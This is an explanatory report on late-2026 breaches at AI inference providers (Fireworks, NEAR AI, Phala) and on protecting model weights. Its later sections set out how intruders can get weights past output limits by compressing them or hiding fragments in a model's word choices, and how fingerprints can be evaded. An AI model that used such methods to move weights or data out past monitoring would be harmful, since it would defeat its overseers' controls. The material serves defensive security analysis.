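Other customers may have waited longer than Notion. According to Claims Journal, Fireworks notified customers of the late-October breach on Monday 9 November, sixteen days after detecting it. A spokesperson said the company was working with "Notion, Cursor and others".

Notion wrote to its customers only one day after it had the confirmed list. It is less clear whether it should have written on 6 November, when it first heard that real data might be involved. The breach affected less than 1% of its workspaces, so a warning to everyone would have been unnecessary for almost all of them, as well as vague. Without waiting for the exact list, Notion could have started looking for keys in the conversations it had sent to Fireworks. That would have meant revoking some keys nobody had stolen, but a key pasted into a chat should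 be replaced anyway, and Notion might have gained several days.

### Real conversations among test data

Fireworks had the transcripts because of Notion's Insights feature. According to HeadTopics' *Notion AIデータ漏洩で法人向けZDRプランでもリスク*, Notion offers companies a plan with zero data retention but had excluded Insights from that promise because the feature can't work without saved conversations. Notion sent the saved requests and answers to Fireworks for analysis, and the endpoint it used there kept them despite the contract. A company that had chosen zero retention could therefore still be affected by the breach.

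Fireworks says it has seen no effect on the services that retain nothing by default, and no evidence that prompts or outputs leaked from them. It has not explained how Notion's endpoint relates to those services. The two companies' statements could both be true if the endpoint did not use the default retention setting, or if someone had copied conversations into the development system for testing. In either case, Fireworks' assurance about live traffic is of little use to Notion's customers, because stored copies of the same conversations leaked.

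Copies of records on development machines also slow an investigation. In a production system, each record normally belongs to an account, and the software logs who opens it. Engineers who copy records out for testing often omit the account details, rename the files and mix them with made-up examples. Investigators then have to work out where each file came from by reading its contents, and in this case there were tens of thousands of files.

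A first look could easily suggest that everything was synthetic, because engineers write test conversations to resemble real ones, and a real conversation without its author's name looks much like a test. A small sample can also miss the real records. To use invented numbers, if 2% of the records in a folder come from real customers, someone who reads 50 at random has a 36% chance of finding only synthetic ones. Reading 300 reduces that chance to about 0.2%. Alternatively, the small dataset Fireworks reported on 2 November could have been entirely synthetic, with the transcripts in another dataset that investigators found later. Notion's calendar is consistent with both explanations.

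A better first message would have separated what Fireworks had checked from what it had not. "We have read 50 of 20,000 records, and all 50 were synthetic" gives a customer a much better idea of the remaining risk than "synthetic data". Fortunately, Notion didn't rely on the reassurance and cut the connection the next morning, as if the data had been real.

Notion also deleted everything it had at Fireworks that day. This limited what an intruder could take on another visit, but it might have destroyed evidence, because nobody yet knew which files mattered. Fireworks still handed over the affected dataset on 8 November, so either investigators had already copied it or it was somewhere Notion's deletion did not reach, such as the development machines. A customer in this position would do better to ask the provider to preserve a sealed copy before deleting the rest. It should also ask for written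 confirmation that the deletion covers copies outside its own account, since those were probably the ones the intruder found.

### Finding the people in unlabelled transcripts

For the vast majority of affected workspaces, the stolen transcripts did not show who wrote a message or which workspace it came from. They also did not include the results of the assistant's tool calls, such as searches. Arghire (2026), in *Notion Customer Data Compromised in Fireworks AI Hack*, calls most of the transcripts "unattributable". Notion still identified the affected workspaces and gave workspace owners a link that each member could use to download their own transcripts.

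Notion's likely method is to search for the text of each stolen transcript among the original conversations it had saved for Insights. Its own copies presumably still had the labels identifying the workspace and author. A conversation of several hundred words would almost certainly match only one original. A short request such as "Translate this into Spanish" might match hundreds, and there might be no match for a conversation that the user had since deleted.

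Notion then had to decide how to handle doubtful matches. If it showed a transcript to the wrong company, it would cause a new leak. Requiring an exact and unique match avoids that but leaves some people without a notice. A provider can instead warn everyone who might have written a message and release the text only to someone whose authorship is clear.

Notion accordingly told customers who had received no notice that it had not identified them as affected and that they needed to do nothing for now. It promised to write if that changed. Cursor went further, telling users that if they had received no notification, their data was not in the stolen records.

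The missing labels give people some protection. The thief has no copy of Notion's database to match the messages against, so most of them will remain anonymous to outsiders. But Thomas points out in *Notion AI* that the text itself may contain a name, a case number or project details. For example, someone who asks an assistant to improve a letter usually leaves the signature in.

A thief doesn't need labels to find keys in a large pile of text. Many companies start their keys with a recognisable string of characters, so a simple search can find them and show where to use them. Notion could run the same kind of search. It revoked its own keys on 11 November and alerted the issuers of the others on the 12th. By then eighteen or nineteen days had passed since the intrusion, whereas somebody had tested the two company keys that Wiz traced that autumn within half an hour.

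Passwords are harder to detect, since they have no fixed form. A program would probably miss the one in "Use Margaret1962 for the staging site", but the person who typed the sentence will recognise it at once. This is a good reason to let individual members read their own transcripts instead of sending everyone a general warning. Members lose some privacy if the workspace owner can read the transcripts too, because people ask an assistant things they would not ask their employer.

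### Cursor: one key and several further break-ins

Cursor, which SpaceX owns, warned its users on 30 October, and Fireworks first contacted Notion three days later. The warnings were about different things, so the two dates are not really comparable.

Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident*, published on 13 November, traces the attack to the storage key that Fireworks had exposed. The key opened coding sessions, mostly from 2025, from users who had not switched on Cursor's Privacy Mode. It was read-only, which guarded against tampering but still let the attacker read credentials left in a small number of the records. The attacker used those credentials to enter several of the online tools that Cursor's staff worked with.

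Those tools yielded archived source code, customer support conversations, contact details and more credentials, including some that users had sent to the support team. On 29 October the attacker used a stolen credential to put altered copies of Anthropic's Claude Code extension, an add-on for programmers, into the store where Cursor's users download extensions. The copies stayed there for about eleven hours, and at most 5,000 users may have received one. CNA's *Cursor says up to 5,000 users affected by tampered Claude Code extension* reports that the copies tried to give the attacker remote access, but that an important step would have failed on most machines because it needed administrator rights.

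The warning of 30 October was mainly about this extension. It came a day after the attack and included cleaning instructions and a list of traces to look for. CNA's report on the warning doesn't mention Fireworks. Two weeks later, Cursor published the origin of the attack and reported that fewer than 0.05% of users not in Privacy Mode had session records exposed, and less than 0.01% of customers had credentials exposed.

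Cursor says it discovered the intruder through its own monitoring. It does not date that discovery, the theft of the key or any warning from Fireworks, so neither time measure can be calculated. If the key was among the secrets exposed in early October and Fireworks told Cursor promptly, Cursor could have disabled it about three weeks before the extension appeared. If the intruder took the key on 24 October, Cursor had only five days to disable it before the extension appeared.

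After finding the intruder, Cursor disabled the key and began replacing credentials, starting with the riskiest. It also shut down internal and product services "well beyond what the evidence required" and restored them one at a time. The shutdown interrupted some features for customers. Cursor could not know which tool the attacker would reach next, because the attacker had moved between tools using whatever credentials each one contained. Cursor last saw attacker activity on 1 November and blocked that attempt.

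Cursor later replaced all credentials in use across its internal systems, including those with no sign of exposure, and redeployed its production machines. It moved its inference traffic away from Fireworks and, where its suppliers allowed, restricted credentials so they work only from expected locations.

Cursor's notices about stolen credentials were the most useful of the three companies'. Cursor gave administrators a list of the specific keys to replace and asked the issuing services to revoke them. Notion customers first had to read through transcripts to find out whether they had anything to replace.

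### Where the time went

| Customer | Fireworks detected the breach | Fireworks told the customer | The customer knew what was taken | The customer told its own users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber | 6 October | 9 October | 13 October | Letter dated 10 November |
| Notion | Probably 24 October | 2 November | 8 November | From 9 November |
| Cursor | Not clear which breach | Not published | Not published | From 30 October |

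Uber's first notice took three days, and Notion's took nine. Seven days after Fireworks detected the breach, Uber knew that the intruder had taken personal information, although it may have needed longer to list every file. The stolen licences were in storage that Uber controlled, so it could presumably check its own records of who had opened which files. Notion had to wait for Fireworks to find the dataset and send it.

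The positions then reversed. Notion began writing to people within a day, while Uber's letter was dated 28 days after its finding. Uber has not given a reason. It had more work to do, with almost 150,000 people to contact and separate filings to prepare for many states. But identifying those people should have been easier, because every stolen licence had a name and an address on it, while Notion had to work out whose words it was looking at.

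Fireworks was responsible for only three of the 35 days between its detection of the breach and the date on the drivers' letter. For Notion's customers, it was responsible for 15 of the 16 days. Fast notice from the provider is therefore not enough to ensure that the people affected are told quickly. A company can also learn of a breach long before it learns that people's data is involved, which can matter for legal deadlines.

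The provider's name passed down the chain even more slowly. Uber's letters described Fireworks only as a service provider, and TechCrunch identified it. Whittaker writes in *Uber confirms hackers stole thousands of drivers’ license information in data breach* that Uber then confirmed the name and referred further questions to Fireworks, whose spokesperson confirmed the breach but did not address the questions. The name is much more useful to other companies that use Fireworks than to drivers, because a report linking Fireworks to the leaked driver's licences would have shown those companies in October that more than secrets was at risk.

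### Fireworks' repairs and its critics

Fireworks hired Unit 42, the investigations arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, and notified law enforcement. It revoked and replaced credentials and service accounts, removed unnecessary privileges and made it harder to create new credentials without authorisation, according to Cybernews' *Uber confirms data breach exposing thousands of drivers’ personal information*. 杨 adds that Fireworks narrowed the paths between its networks, restricted access to its storage and analysis systems, and strengthened its logging.

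Fireworks also temporarily stopped customers from uploading and downloading datasets themselves for batch inference and some kinds of training, and moved certain training jobs to a more isolated environment. Blocking downloads removes one way for a thief with a customer's credentials to collect data in bulk, but it also hinders customers who want to retrieve their own data before leaving. A provider that blocks downloads should offer these customers another way to get their data, such as a transfer that its staff check by hand.

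Much of the published criticism is aimed at Fireworks' customers. Da Costa's *Hackers Stole Uber Drivers' License Data Through an AI Vendor* argues that companies should keep less identity data, limit what vendors can reach and write rapid-notification clauses into their contracts. The advice to keep less data is sound. Cursor's exposed records were mostly from the previous year, and if Cursor had removed them once Fireworks had finished with them, the key would have given access to far fewer records. A notification clause would have helped Notion, but only if the deadline ran from the first sign of an intrusion. If it had run from when Fireworks confirmed that customer data was involved, the message of 6 November would have arrived before the deadline.

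David recommends that customers practise cutting off a vendor quickly. All three managed to do this, with some disruption. Notion switched off Insights and stopped serving open-weight models through Fireworks, and Cursor had to send its inference traffic elsewhere. Such a move is possible at short notice because many hosts offer the same open models. A company can't do this if its only copy of a custom model is on the breached platform, so it would be wise to keep another copy of the weights under its own control.

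None of this advice covers the eighteen days between Fireworks' discovery of the first breach and the second breach. Replacing its own credentials could not have kept out an intruder who came in through another company's systems. But Fireworks could have used that time to find where it held customers' data and remove that data from the development machines.

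## NEAR AI in November 2026: what hardware-protected inference did and did not protect

Fireworks had promised Notion by contract to keep none of its data, and kept some anyway. Confidential computing is meant to make such promises unnecessary by running models in hardware-protected memory that the provider cannot read. NEAR AI, the AI arm of the NEAR Protocol blockchain project, sells this kind of inference. On 8 November 2026 an intruder was in a position to read customers' requests on one of its servers, including those sent in confidential mode. The protected hardware seems to have worked as designed, but the program running inside it had a flaw.

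### How a confidential request works

A program has to decrypt a prompt before a model can answer it, and whoever controls the machine can normally read that program's memory. A trusted execution environment, or enclave, blocks that access. According to RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, the processor encrypts data before storing it in the enclave's memory and decrypts it only for computation. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's 2025 design guide, *Confidential Inference Systems*, adds that even the operating system's kernel cannot read an enclave's memory, and that the hardware disables the debugging tools used to watch a running program.

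Inference runs mostly on the graphics processor, so the protection has to extend there too. Some graphics processors, including NVIDIA's H100, have their own enclave and exchange encrypted data with the main processor. With others, designers can give the main processor's enclave sole access to the graphics processor, but this is less secure because data travels between the two unencrypted.

The customer also needs to know what software is in the enclave, since a program that copied every prompt to a stranger would run there just as well. A request therefore begins with a check:

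1. As the software loads, the hardware measures it. The measurement consists of hashes, short fingerprints that change if anyone alters the software.
2. The program in the enclave creates a new pair of encryption keys and keeps the private one in protected memory.
3. The hardware signs a document containing the measurement and the public key. This step is known as attestation.
4. The customer's software checks the signature and compares the measurement with that of a version it trusts.
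5. If they match, it encrypts the prompt with the public key. Only the enclave can decrypt it, and the answer comes back encrypted as well.

A private model's weights can enter an enclave through a similar exchange. The weights arrive encrypted, and a separate key service sends the decryption key only if the enclave has an approved measurement. NVIDIA applies the same rule to containers, which get their secrets only after their software is verified as intact.

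NEAR AI says this arrangement shuts out the host's operating system, the company operating the graphics processors, and NEAR AI itself. An intruder who takes over the host machine or a dishonest employee should see only encrypted memory. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* adds that a court can't make a provider hand over queries it can't read.

The program in the enclave still has to work on decrypted data. Some methods can compute on data without decrypting it, and *SoK* (Yaluhin, 2026) compares them with enclaves and other approaches. But Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider these methods too immature for the scale and speed that AI inference needs. For now, a customer who uses an enclave has to trust the code inside it.

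### What the intruder reached

At NEAR AI that code included SGLang, an open-source program that receives requests, runs them through a model and returns the answers. According to NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026), the intruder exploited a flaw in SGLang to run commands on one inference server, and from there got into the company's wider infrastructure.

The intruder downloaded the names and email addresses of about 100 users, along with plan and balance information for some accounts, from an internal system behind Private Chat, a feature NEAR AI had already deprecated. The intruder also retrieved the chat history, settings and logs of 18 AI agents on an older deployment that did not use enclaves. Logs exposed access keys belonging to two cloud customers. On 8 November, the intruder could also have watched requests as the server processed them. NEAR AI found no indication that anyone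 had opened stored Private Chat conversations or uploaded files.

Much of the confirmed loss thus came from old products. NEAR AI had better protection available when the breach happened, but the 18 agents had not been moved to it. A provider that introduces confidential computing should set a date for shutting down services that run without it, because customers may not know which kind they are using.

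Limiting which services the inference server could reach might have protected the 100 users and the agents after the intruder got in, though not the requests on that server. In the design that Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend, an enclave can communicate only through one narrow channel to its host, and the provider lists in advance which services it may reach. A server restricted this way should have no path to the account records of an old chat feature.

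The enclaves may have limited the damage elsewhere. NEAR AI reports possible exposure of live requests on only one server, although the intruder had reached other parts of its infrastructure. On a platform without enclaves, someone with administrator rights on the other hosts could have read requests there too. However, the intruder may not have tried to read requests on those hosts.

### Why attestation did not help

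Attestation proves which program is running, but not that the program is free of flaws. The hardware measures the software as it loads, so an intruder who exploits a flaw later can change what the program does without changing the measured files. A customer who asked NEAR AI's server for proof on 8 November, while the intruder was inside, would probably have received a valid one.

According to The Block, NEAR AI wrote that "Confidential computing protects data from the operator and the host" but acknowledged that this does not cover flaws in the software running inside the protected environment. Anthropic has described confidential inference as making data readable only on "servers that can prove themselves trustworthy". That proof shows only which software a server is running, so people still have to judge whether to trust the software.

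In June 2025, Pattern Labs and Anthropic had already warned that errors in how an enclave's program reads incoming data could let an attacker run code inside the enclave. The Hacker News' *AI Flaws in Amazon Bedrock, LangSmith, and SGLang Enable Data Exfiltration* (2026) reported in March that SGLang had a history of such problems. It isn't clear whether NEAR AI's intruder used one of those flaws or a newer one.

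Two features of confidential inference can make a flaw of this kind worse. An inference program usually handles many customers' requests together to make full use of an expensive processor, so one flaw can expose all of them. The enclave keeps the operator out but doesn't separate the customers inside it. Giving each customer a separate enclave would separate them, but each customer would then have to pay for a processor that is often idle. The provider also can't screen encrypted requests for signs of an attack before they reach the enclave, so any screening program has to run inside it and could also have a flaw.

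The obvious remedy is to put less software in the enclave. Pattern Labs and Anthropic advise starting from an empty container image and adding only what the model needs. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* goes further, proposing minimal, purpose-built features and formal methods (mathematical proofs that a program meets its specification) for the most critical parts. RAND acknowledges that fixed software and limited connectivity make its design unsuitable for general use. A commercial host would find the design particularly hard to follow, because customers expect new models soon after release and each model may need changes to the inference program.

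### Containment and notice

NEAR AI paused access to its cloud service during the investigation. According to The Block, the company revoked active sessions, administrators' credentials and the two exposed customer keys, replaced the agents' tokens, and took Private Chat offline. It patched SGLang on every inference server, including those the intruder was not known to have entered, and then restored the service.

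After patching an enclave, the provider also has to remove the old version's measurement from the key service's approved list, a step that ordinary servers don't need. The old version still produces a genuine measurement, and the key service will keep accepting it while it is on the list. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that an attacker could start up a retired enclave, exploit its known flaw and collect decryption keys. Customers who keep their own lists have to remove the old measurement too.

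Customers can check the repair for themselves. The patched program has a different measurement, and NEAR AI publishes the code and configuration of its confidential service, so a customer can ask a server for proof that it is running the new version. Fireworks' customers had to take the company's word for its repairs. Few customers will check by hand, so the check is most useful when their software runs it automatically before every request.

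NEAR AI published its report on Monday 9 November, one day after the date on which it says requests may have been exposed. It also contacted the affected users and the owners of the 18 agents individually. The Block does not say when these messages were sent or when the intrusion was detected, so the time to first notice cannot be calculated.

It is also unclear whether "affected users" includes everyone whose requests passed through the compromised server on 8 November. These people may need to do more than the 100 whose names and email addresses the intruder downloaded, because someone else could now have any password or key in their prompts. They had also chosen confidential mode, presumably because their prompts were sensitive.

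### Other designs, and attacks on the chips

On 25 November 2026, Sam Altman announced that OpenAI was testing a similar service, Private Inference, with a small group of companies. In September, OpenAI began introducing a companion tool that checks requests for abuse without OpenAI keeping the customer's data. Apple uses a comparable approach, Private Cloud Compute, for Siri requests that it processes in the cloud. Apple publishes its server software for outsiders to inspect, and a user's device automatically refuses to send a request to a server whose measurement is not in a public log. NEAR AI leaves checking to developers, who can fetch the signed proofs from a web address.

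Pattern Labs and Anthropic distinguish between keeping a customer's prompts secret and keeping a model's weights secret, and a service sold as confidential can do either without the other. In one common arrangement, the provider decrypts the prompt before passing it to the enclave, so the provider can read the prompt even though the enclave protects the weights from it. Customers comparing services should therefore ask where their encrypted connection ends. At Phala, another provider of confidential computing, it ends inside the enclave. Phala's *Private Inference* page puts the slowdown at 5% to 15% compared with unprotected hardware, which seems modest for the protection provided.

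All these designs depend on the chips, which researchers attacked successfully in 2025. In the WireTap attack, they put a home-made device costing less than $1,000 between a server's processor and its memory. The processor always encrypted the same data at the same address the same way, so by watching for repeats they could work out the secret key that Intel's older system, SGX, uses to sign its proofs. Someone with that key can make an unprotected machine look like a genuine enclave.

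Phala responded by replacing SGX with Intel's newer system, TDX, and NVIDIA's protected graphics processors. It pointed out that these used a newer type of memory, DDR5, which WireTap did not cover. Researchers then published an attack on DDR5 systems. Phala told its customers they did not need to do anything, and began work on a way to prove that a server is physically in a trustworthy data centre.

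Both attacks require physical access to the server. They are therefore a minor concern in most breaches, where the intruder is remote, but a serious one for a customer who chose confidential computing because it did not trust the data centre's operators. Proof of a server's location helps only if the customer trusts whoever guards the building.

### Investigating without reading customers' data

Notion worked out whom to warn by reading the transcripts stolen from Fireworks. A provider whose hardware prevents it from reading customers' requests can't do this. The hardware also disables debugging, so staff can't take the usual step of copying the enclave's memory from outside to see what an intruder's code is doing there. The evidence in that memory disappears when the machine restarts.

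NEAR AI looked for signs that someone had opened stored conversations and found none, but it could say only that the intruder might have seen live requests. Reading memory, like eavesdropping on a network, leaves few traces, and investigators have even less to examine when the memory is inside an enclave.

However, much of a breach investigation doesn't require customers' data. Phala's own breach in June 2026 shows how much investigators can learn from other records. Phala rents out confidential virtual machines, each of which is an enclave, and customers can set a script that runs just before their own programs start. According to Phala's *Post-Mortem* (2026), part of its interface did not check whether the person changing a script owned the machine. An attacker used this flaw to put their own script on about 100 customers' machines. Each machine restarted, decrypted its owner's secrets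 as usual and ran the script, which sent the secrets to the attacker. The attack did not affect the hardware or the signing of proofs.

Phala had saved a record of each machine's settings before and after every change. It could therefore search for the altered scripts, list the machines that had them and restore the originals without seeing what customers kept on those machines.

| Phala, 31 May and 1 June 2026 (UTC) | Event |
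|---|---|
| 31 May, 22:26 | First confirmed change to a customer's machine |
| 1 June, 14:47 | A customer reports something odd |
| 1 June, 15:47 | Phala fixes the flaw |
| 1 June, 15:53 | Phala has stopped all affected machines and undone the changes |
| 1 June, 18:50 | Phala publishes a notice |

Phala's *Security incident notice* (2026), published that evening, says the company had already emailed the affected customers. If so, Phala first notified them within about four hours, compared with a day at Braintrust and nine days for Fireworks to notify Notion. Phala told the owners to treat all the secrets on each machine as stolen, without trying to establish which ones the attacker had copied, so they could act immediately.

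Phala also told customers who had received no email that they were not affected. OpenCode made the same claim after its breach, but Phala had better grounds for it, because this attack could not work without leaving an entry in the change records. However, nobody was watching those records at the time, and the attacker had been changing customers' machines for more than 16 hours, at a deliberately slow three to five requests a minute, before a customer noticed.

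NEAR AI's case is harder because the intruder didn't need to change any settings to watch requests. But a host normally keeps billing records of which account sent a request and when, and its router may record which server handled it. The host could use these records to list everyone who used the compromised server on 8 November and advise them to treat that day's prompts as read. Customers would have to check for themselves what they had sent, which is easier if they keep their own copies. Anthropic is testing a system for controlling misuse that lets companies do this.

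A signed receipt could serve the same purpose without the provider keeping the list. Phala attaches one to every response and presents it as a substitute for logs. The receipt identifies the session that handled the request, though it can't show whether an intruder was reading the exchange. If a provider published the sessions it believed were compromised, customers could compare them with their receipts.

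Providers can also plant canary tokens, which are bait that reveals a leak when someone uses it. HD Moore of the security company Dragos sent nearly two million prompts containing such tokens, including working Amazon keys for empty accounts, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026). He sent each token only once, to a single provider, so any later use showed that someone had seen the prompt and which provider had received it. Moore found that intruders had breached at least three inference providers. At one, they copied every request as it arrived, and at two they took requests marked for zero data retention. Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof* reports that thieves tested some of the keys within hours.

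A confidential host could send bait of this kind through its own service every day. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one request in 10,000 contains a bait key and an intruder copies 100,000 requests, including about ten bait keys. If the intruder has a 20% chance of testing each key, the chance that at least one alerts the host is about 89%. An intruder interested only in business plans would have no reason to test the keys, and an alert would not show whose other prompts were copied.

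Keeping full logs of prompts would make an investigation easier, but it would also give an intruder more to steal. At NEAR AI, the intruder found the two customers' keys in logs. If an intruder gets in for one day and can read both stored prompts and live traffic, a host that stores prompts for 30 days exposes 31 days' worth, while a host that stores none exposes one day's worth. Stored prompts would rarely help catch an intruder sooner, since staff usually detect a break-in from how machines and accounts behave. A host therefore loses fairly little by discarding prompts, provided it keeps detailed records of logins, settings changes, key releases and network traffic, and has someone watching them.

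## Model weights after a breach: theft and tampering

A host can discard prompts, but it has to keep a customer's model to answer requests. After a breach, the owner will want to know whether the intruder copied or changed the model. Copying leaves the file unchanged, so investigators can detect it only from records of who read the file and what left the network. They can detect a change by comparing the file with a reliable record of its earlier contents, if one exists.

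### Security levels for weights

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) sets out five security levels for AI developers, based on interviews with 32 experts. Each level is defined by the attackers that a system could probably stop, starting with amateurs at SL1, the lowest. Each higher level adds measures to those below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
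| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic or moderate efforts | Keep all copies of the weights on a few monitored systems |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and dishonest employees | Let staff use the weights only through software that makes copying hard |
| SL4 | Most operations by leading state-backed groups | Limit the output rate in hardware, and use confidential computing |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Store the weights on a completely isolated network, except those in production use |

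SL3 is meant to stop attackers like the criminal group that Fireworks blamed for its early-October breach. But RAND wrote for companies guarding a few very valuable models of their own, and some of its advice is hard for a host to follow. For example, a host that loads each customer's model onto whichever machines are free will struggle to keep the number of copies small. It can still delete those working copies when a machine is reassigned, keep weights off development machines, and stop staff accounts from reading weight files directly.

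Some developers have adopted parts of this. Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it had put more than 100 security controls in place, including a rule that two people must approve access to weights and preliminary limits on outgoing data. The controls are meant mainly to stop sophisticated non-state attackers, which roughly corresponds to SL3.

A draft by Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), goes much further. Under it, the most sensitive weights stay on a network with no outside connections, which isn't possible for a company selling AI over the internet. Another part of the draft would suit a host: weights reach the graphics processor encrypted, and only the processor can decrypt them, so an intruder who controls the rest of the machine can't read them. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that current chips don't fully support this.

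A host can get some of the same protection now by encrypting each customer's weights and releasing the key only after attestation, as confidential services do. An intruder who copies the encrypted file then can't use it, whether it holds a large model or a small adapter, although a flaw in the approved program could still expose the weights. Encryption also does little to protect the know-how behind a model, which, as RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out, is spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories.

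### How long a copy takes

A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at 2 bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes, or 1.12 trillion bits. The time a thief needs to copy it is the number of bits divided by the connection speed.

| File | Size | At 1 gigabit per second | At 10 megabits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70-billion-parameter model | 140 GB | 19 minutes | 31 hours |
| The same model, heavily compressed | 10 GB | 80 seconds | 2 hours 14 minutes |
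| Adapter | 200 MB | 1.6 seconds | Under 3 minutes |

A limit of 10 megabits per second therefore gives the host more than a day to notice the theft of the full model, but almost no time to notice the theft of an adapter. To make the adapter take 31 hours as well, the host would have to slow the connection to about 14 kilobits per second, the speed of a dial-up modem in the early 1990s. Thiergart and colleagues state that limits on outgoing data work only if the model is much larger than the output that has to leave, and that otherwise the owner needs other controls.

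The compressed size in the table comes from an experiment in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera et al., 2026). Companies that compress a model normally need it to run quickly afterwards, but a thief can take the time to repair it. Brown and colleagues compressed a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 16 bits per parameter to 1.15, then trained it further to repair the damage. Its score on a general-knowledge test fell only from 56.5% to 54.9%. The repair used about 0.01% as much text as the original training.

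The evidence for larger models is weaker. A 7-billion-parameter model compressed to about 1.5 bits per parameter dropped from 70.5% to 48.5%, although it got only a twentieth as much repair training. Brown and colleagues found signs that a 70-billion-parameter model would compress even better, but they didn't repair and test one. Still, a host that bases its limit on a model's full size probably has much less time than it thinks.

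### Whether limits on outgoing data are practical

Some of RAND's experts thought such limits extremely useful and easy to tolerate, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use.

A tight limit on outgoing data is easier to defend for a service that produces only text. Brown and colleagues assume that a typical user receives ten pages a day, or 240,000 bits. If users spread their requests evenly over the day, 10 megabits per second would be enough for about 3.6 million of them. Images and video need far more. People use a repository such as Hugging Face to download whole models, so a tight limit there would block customers as well as thieves. A company that offers both services could limit outgoing data from its inference machines and send downloads through a separate, closely monitored route.

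An intruder who controls an inference server can also try to get around a limit on outgoing data by hiding pieces of the weights in ordinary-looking answers to accomplices. Brown and colleagues analyze this attack for a model with 1.8 trillion parameters and an attacker with 200,000 fake accounts. Under their assumptions for text, the theft would take about 6,000 days without compression and 188 days with 32-fold compression. If the defender has a 0.1% chance of noticing the theft each day, compression raises the attacker's chance of finishing undetected from about 0.25% to 83%.

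*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a defence against intruders who smuggle out a model's weights by hiding data in its word choices, which are usually partly random. If the host fixes the random numbers in advance, a second, isolated server can rerun a request and check whether the model would have picked the same words. Small differences in how machines do arithmetic also cause some mismatches, so an intruder could still hide a little data among them. In a test on a 30-billion-parameter model, the method cut the hidden data to less than 0.5% of what the intruder could otherwise have sent. Rinberg and colleagues estimate that stealing a one-terabyte model would then take more than 200 days instead of about one day. At the same rate, however, stealing a 200-megabyte adapter would take only about an hour.

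After a breach, a host can add up its outgoing traffic to give a large model's owner a fairly convincing answer about whether the weights were stolen. If far less than 10 gigabytes left the affected machines during the whole intrusion, nobody took a usable copy of a 70-billion-parameter model over the network. An adapter is too small to stand out in these totals, so its owner needs a log of every program and account that read the file, or of every release of its decryption key. Owners of large models also need these logs if the host can't account for all its traffic. Fireworks described the weights stolen from it only as incomplete, and a log of reads could show each owner which parts were taken.

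### Recognising a stolen model

If someone has copied the weights, the owner will next want to know who is using them. The owner can use fingerprinting to compare a suspect model with the original and judge whether one derives from the other. This works much better if the owner can examine the suspect model's weights, for example because the thief has published them.

*AttnDiff* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used that access to give models pairs of slightly different prompts and compare how their internal attention shifted. Models derived from the original scored above 0.98 for similarity, and unrelated ones below 0.22.

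A thief who sells access to a stolen model will usually keep the weights hidden. Han, Kang and colleagues, *SetPrint* (2026), therefore compared models using only their answers. They sent two models the same questions with a few letters swapped and compared how each model's answers changed. On a test with 149 models, their method recognised about 40% of the derived models while wrongly flagging at most 1% of the unrelated ones. An earlier method that examines a model's internals recognised 63% on the same test, well short of the nearly perfect separation that Zhang and colleagues report. Results therefore evidently depend a lot on which models a test includes.

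Even a 1% false-alarm rate is high for a wide search. If an owner checks 1,000 services and one of them runs the stolen model, the method would flag about ten services that don't run it and have a 40% chance of flagging the one that does. A match is therefore a reason to investigate but poor grounds for an accusation.

Most customers adapt a public model, so a fingerprint that identifies the public model doesn't show that anyone stole the customer's version. *Who Built This Model?* (Chen, Shang and Liu, 2026) compared more than 110 pairs of models and could also detect differences between models built on the same base, such as how much data their developers had used to adapt them. That is closer to what a customer needs, but it again requires the suspect's weights.

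An owner can prepare for theft by training the model to give an odd answer to a secret question. Some of these planted fingerprints are fragile. In tests reported in *KinGuard* (2026), ordinary further training completely erased one earlier kind, while KinGuard's own fingerprint survived when the researchers merged the model with another. A thief may also try to hide a fingerprint deliberately. Nasery, Contente and colleagues, *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025), played the part of a dishonest host and got past all ten methods they tested in 65% to 100% of the checks, with little loss in the quality of ordinary answers. (KinGuard was not among the ten.)

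Brown and colleagues tested a watermark in the weights themselves. Each copy's watermark can record when and where the host made that copy, so the host could trace a leaked file to the machine it came from. Adding the watermark to one layer of a model took a tenth of a second, and the full record was still readable after further training. They didn't test whether a thief could remove it on purpose, and the owner would need to obtain the stolen weights to read it.

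### Legal demands and retraining

Brown and colleagues list legal action among the uses of a watermark. A legal demand is most likely to work against an identifiable company with a reputation to protect. Nasery and colleagues note that public scrutiny led to the withdrawal in 2024 of Llama3-V, a model derived from another team's without proper credit. An anonymous reseller has much less to lose, and by the time the owner identifies one, others may have copies of the model.

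Retraining doesn't take the old model away from the thief, and it costs far more than running a stolen copy. RAND cited a reported training cost of $78 million for GPT-4, and estimated in 2024 that a thief could run a stolen model for less than half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments). An adapter is much cheaper to retrain. Retraining makes most sense if the old model will soon be obsolete, or if the owner has found personal data in it that future versions should not contain.

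### Personal data inside a stolen model

A model can memorise parts of its training data, so someone who steals only the weights may also get some of that data. In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026), Noor, Lyu and Jiang measured how often this happens. They customised four small models on 75,000 ordinary examples, plus email addresses and phone numbers that each appeared between 1 and 50 times. Then they gave each model the text that came before an address or number and checked whether the model supplied the rest.

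Repetition made the most difference. When items appeared ten times in the training data, one model revealed 64% of them and another 88%. The other two revealed less than 8% even after twenty appearances. In a separate test of 50 items, the second model revealed none after one appearance and 90% after ten. A customer who trains a model on support conversations could easily have the same person's phone number in the data ten times.

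All the models in this experiment learned the personal data through adapters, so an adapter can contain customers' contact details. Limits on outgoing data protect adapters least because the files are small, and a thief who has one can often download the public model it works with.

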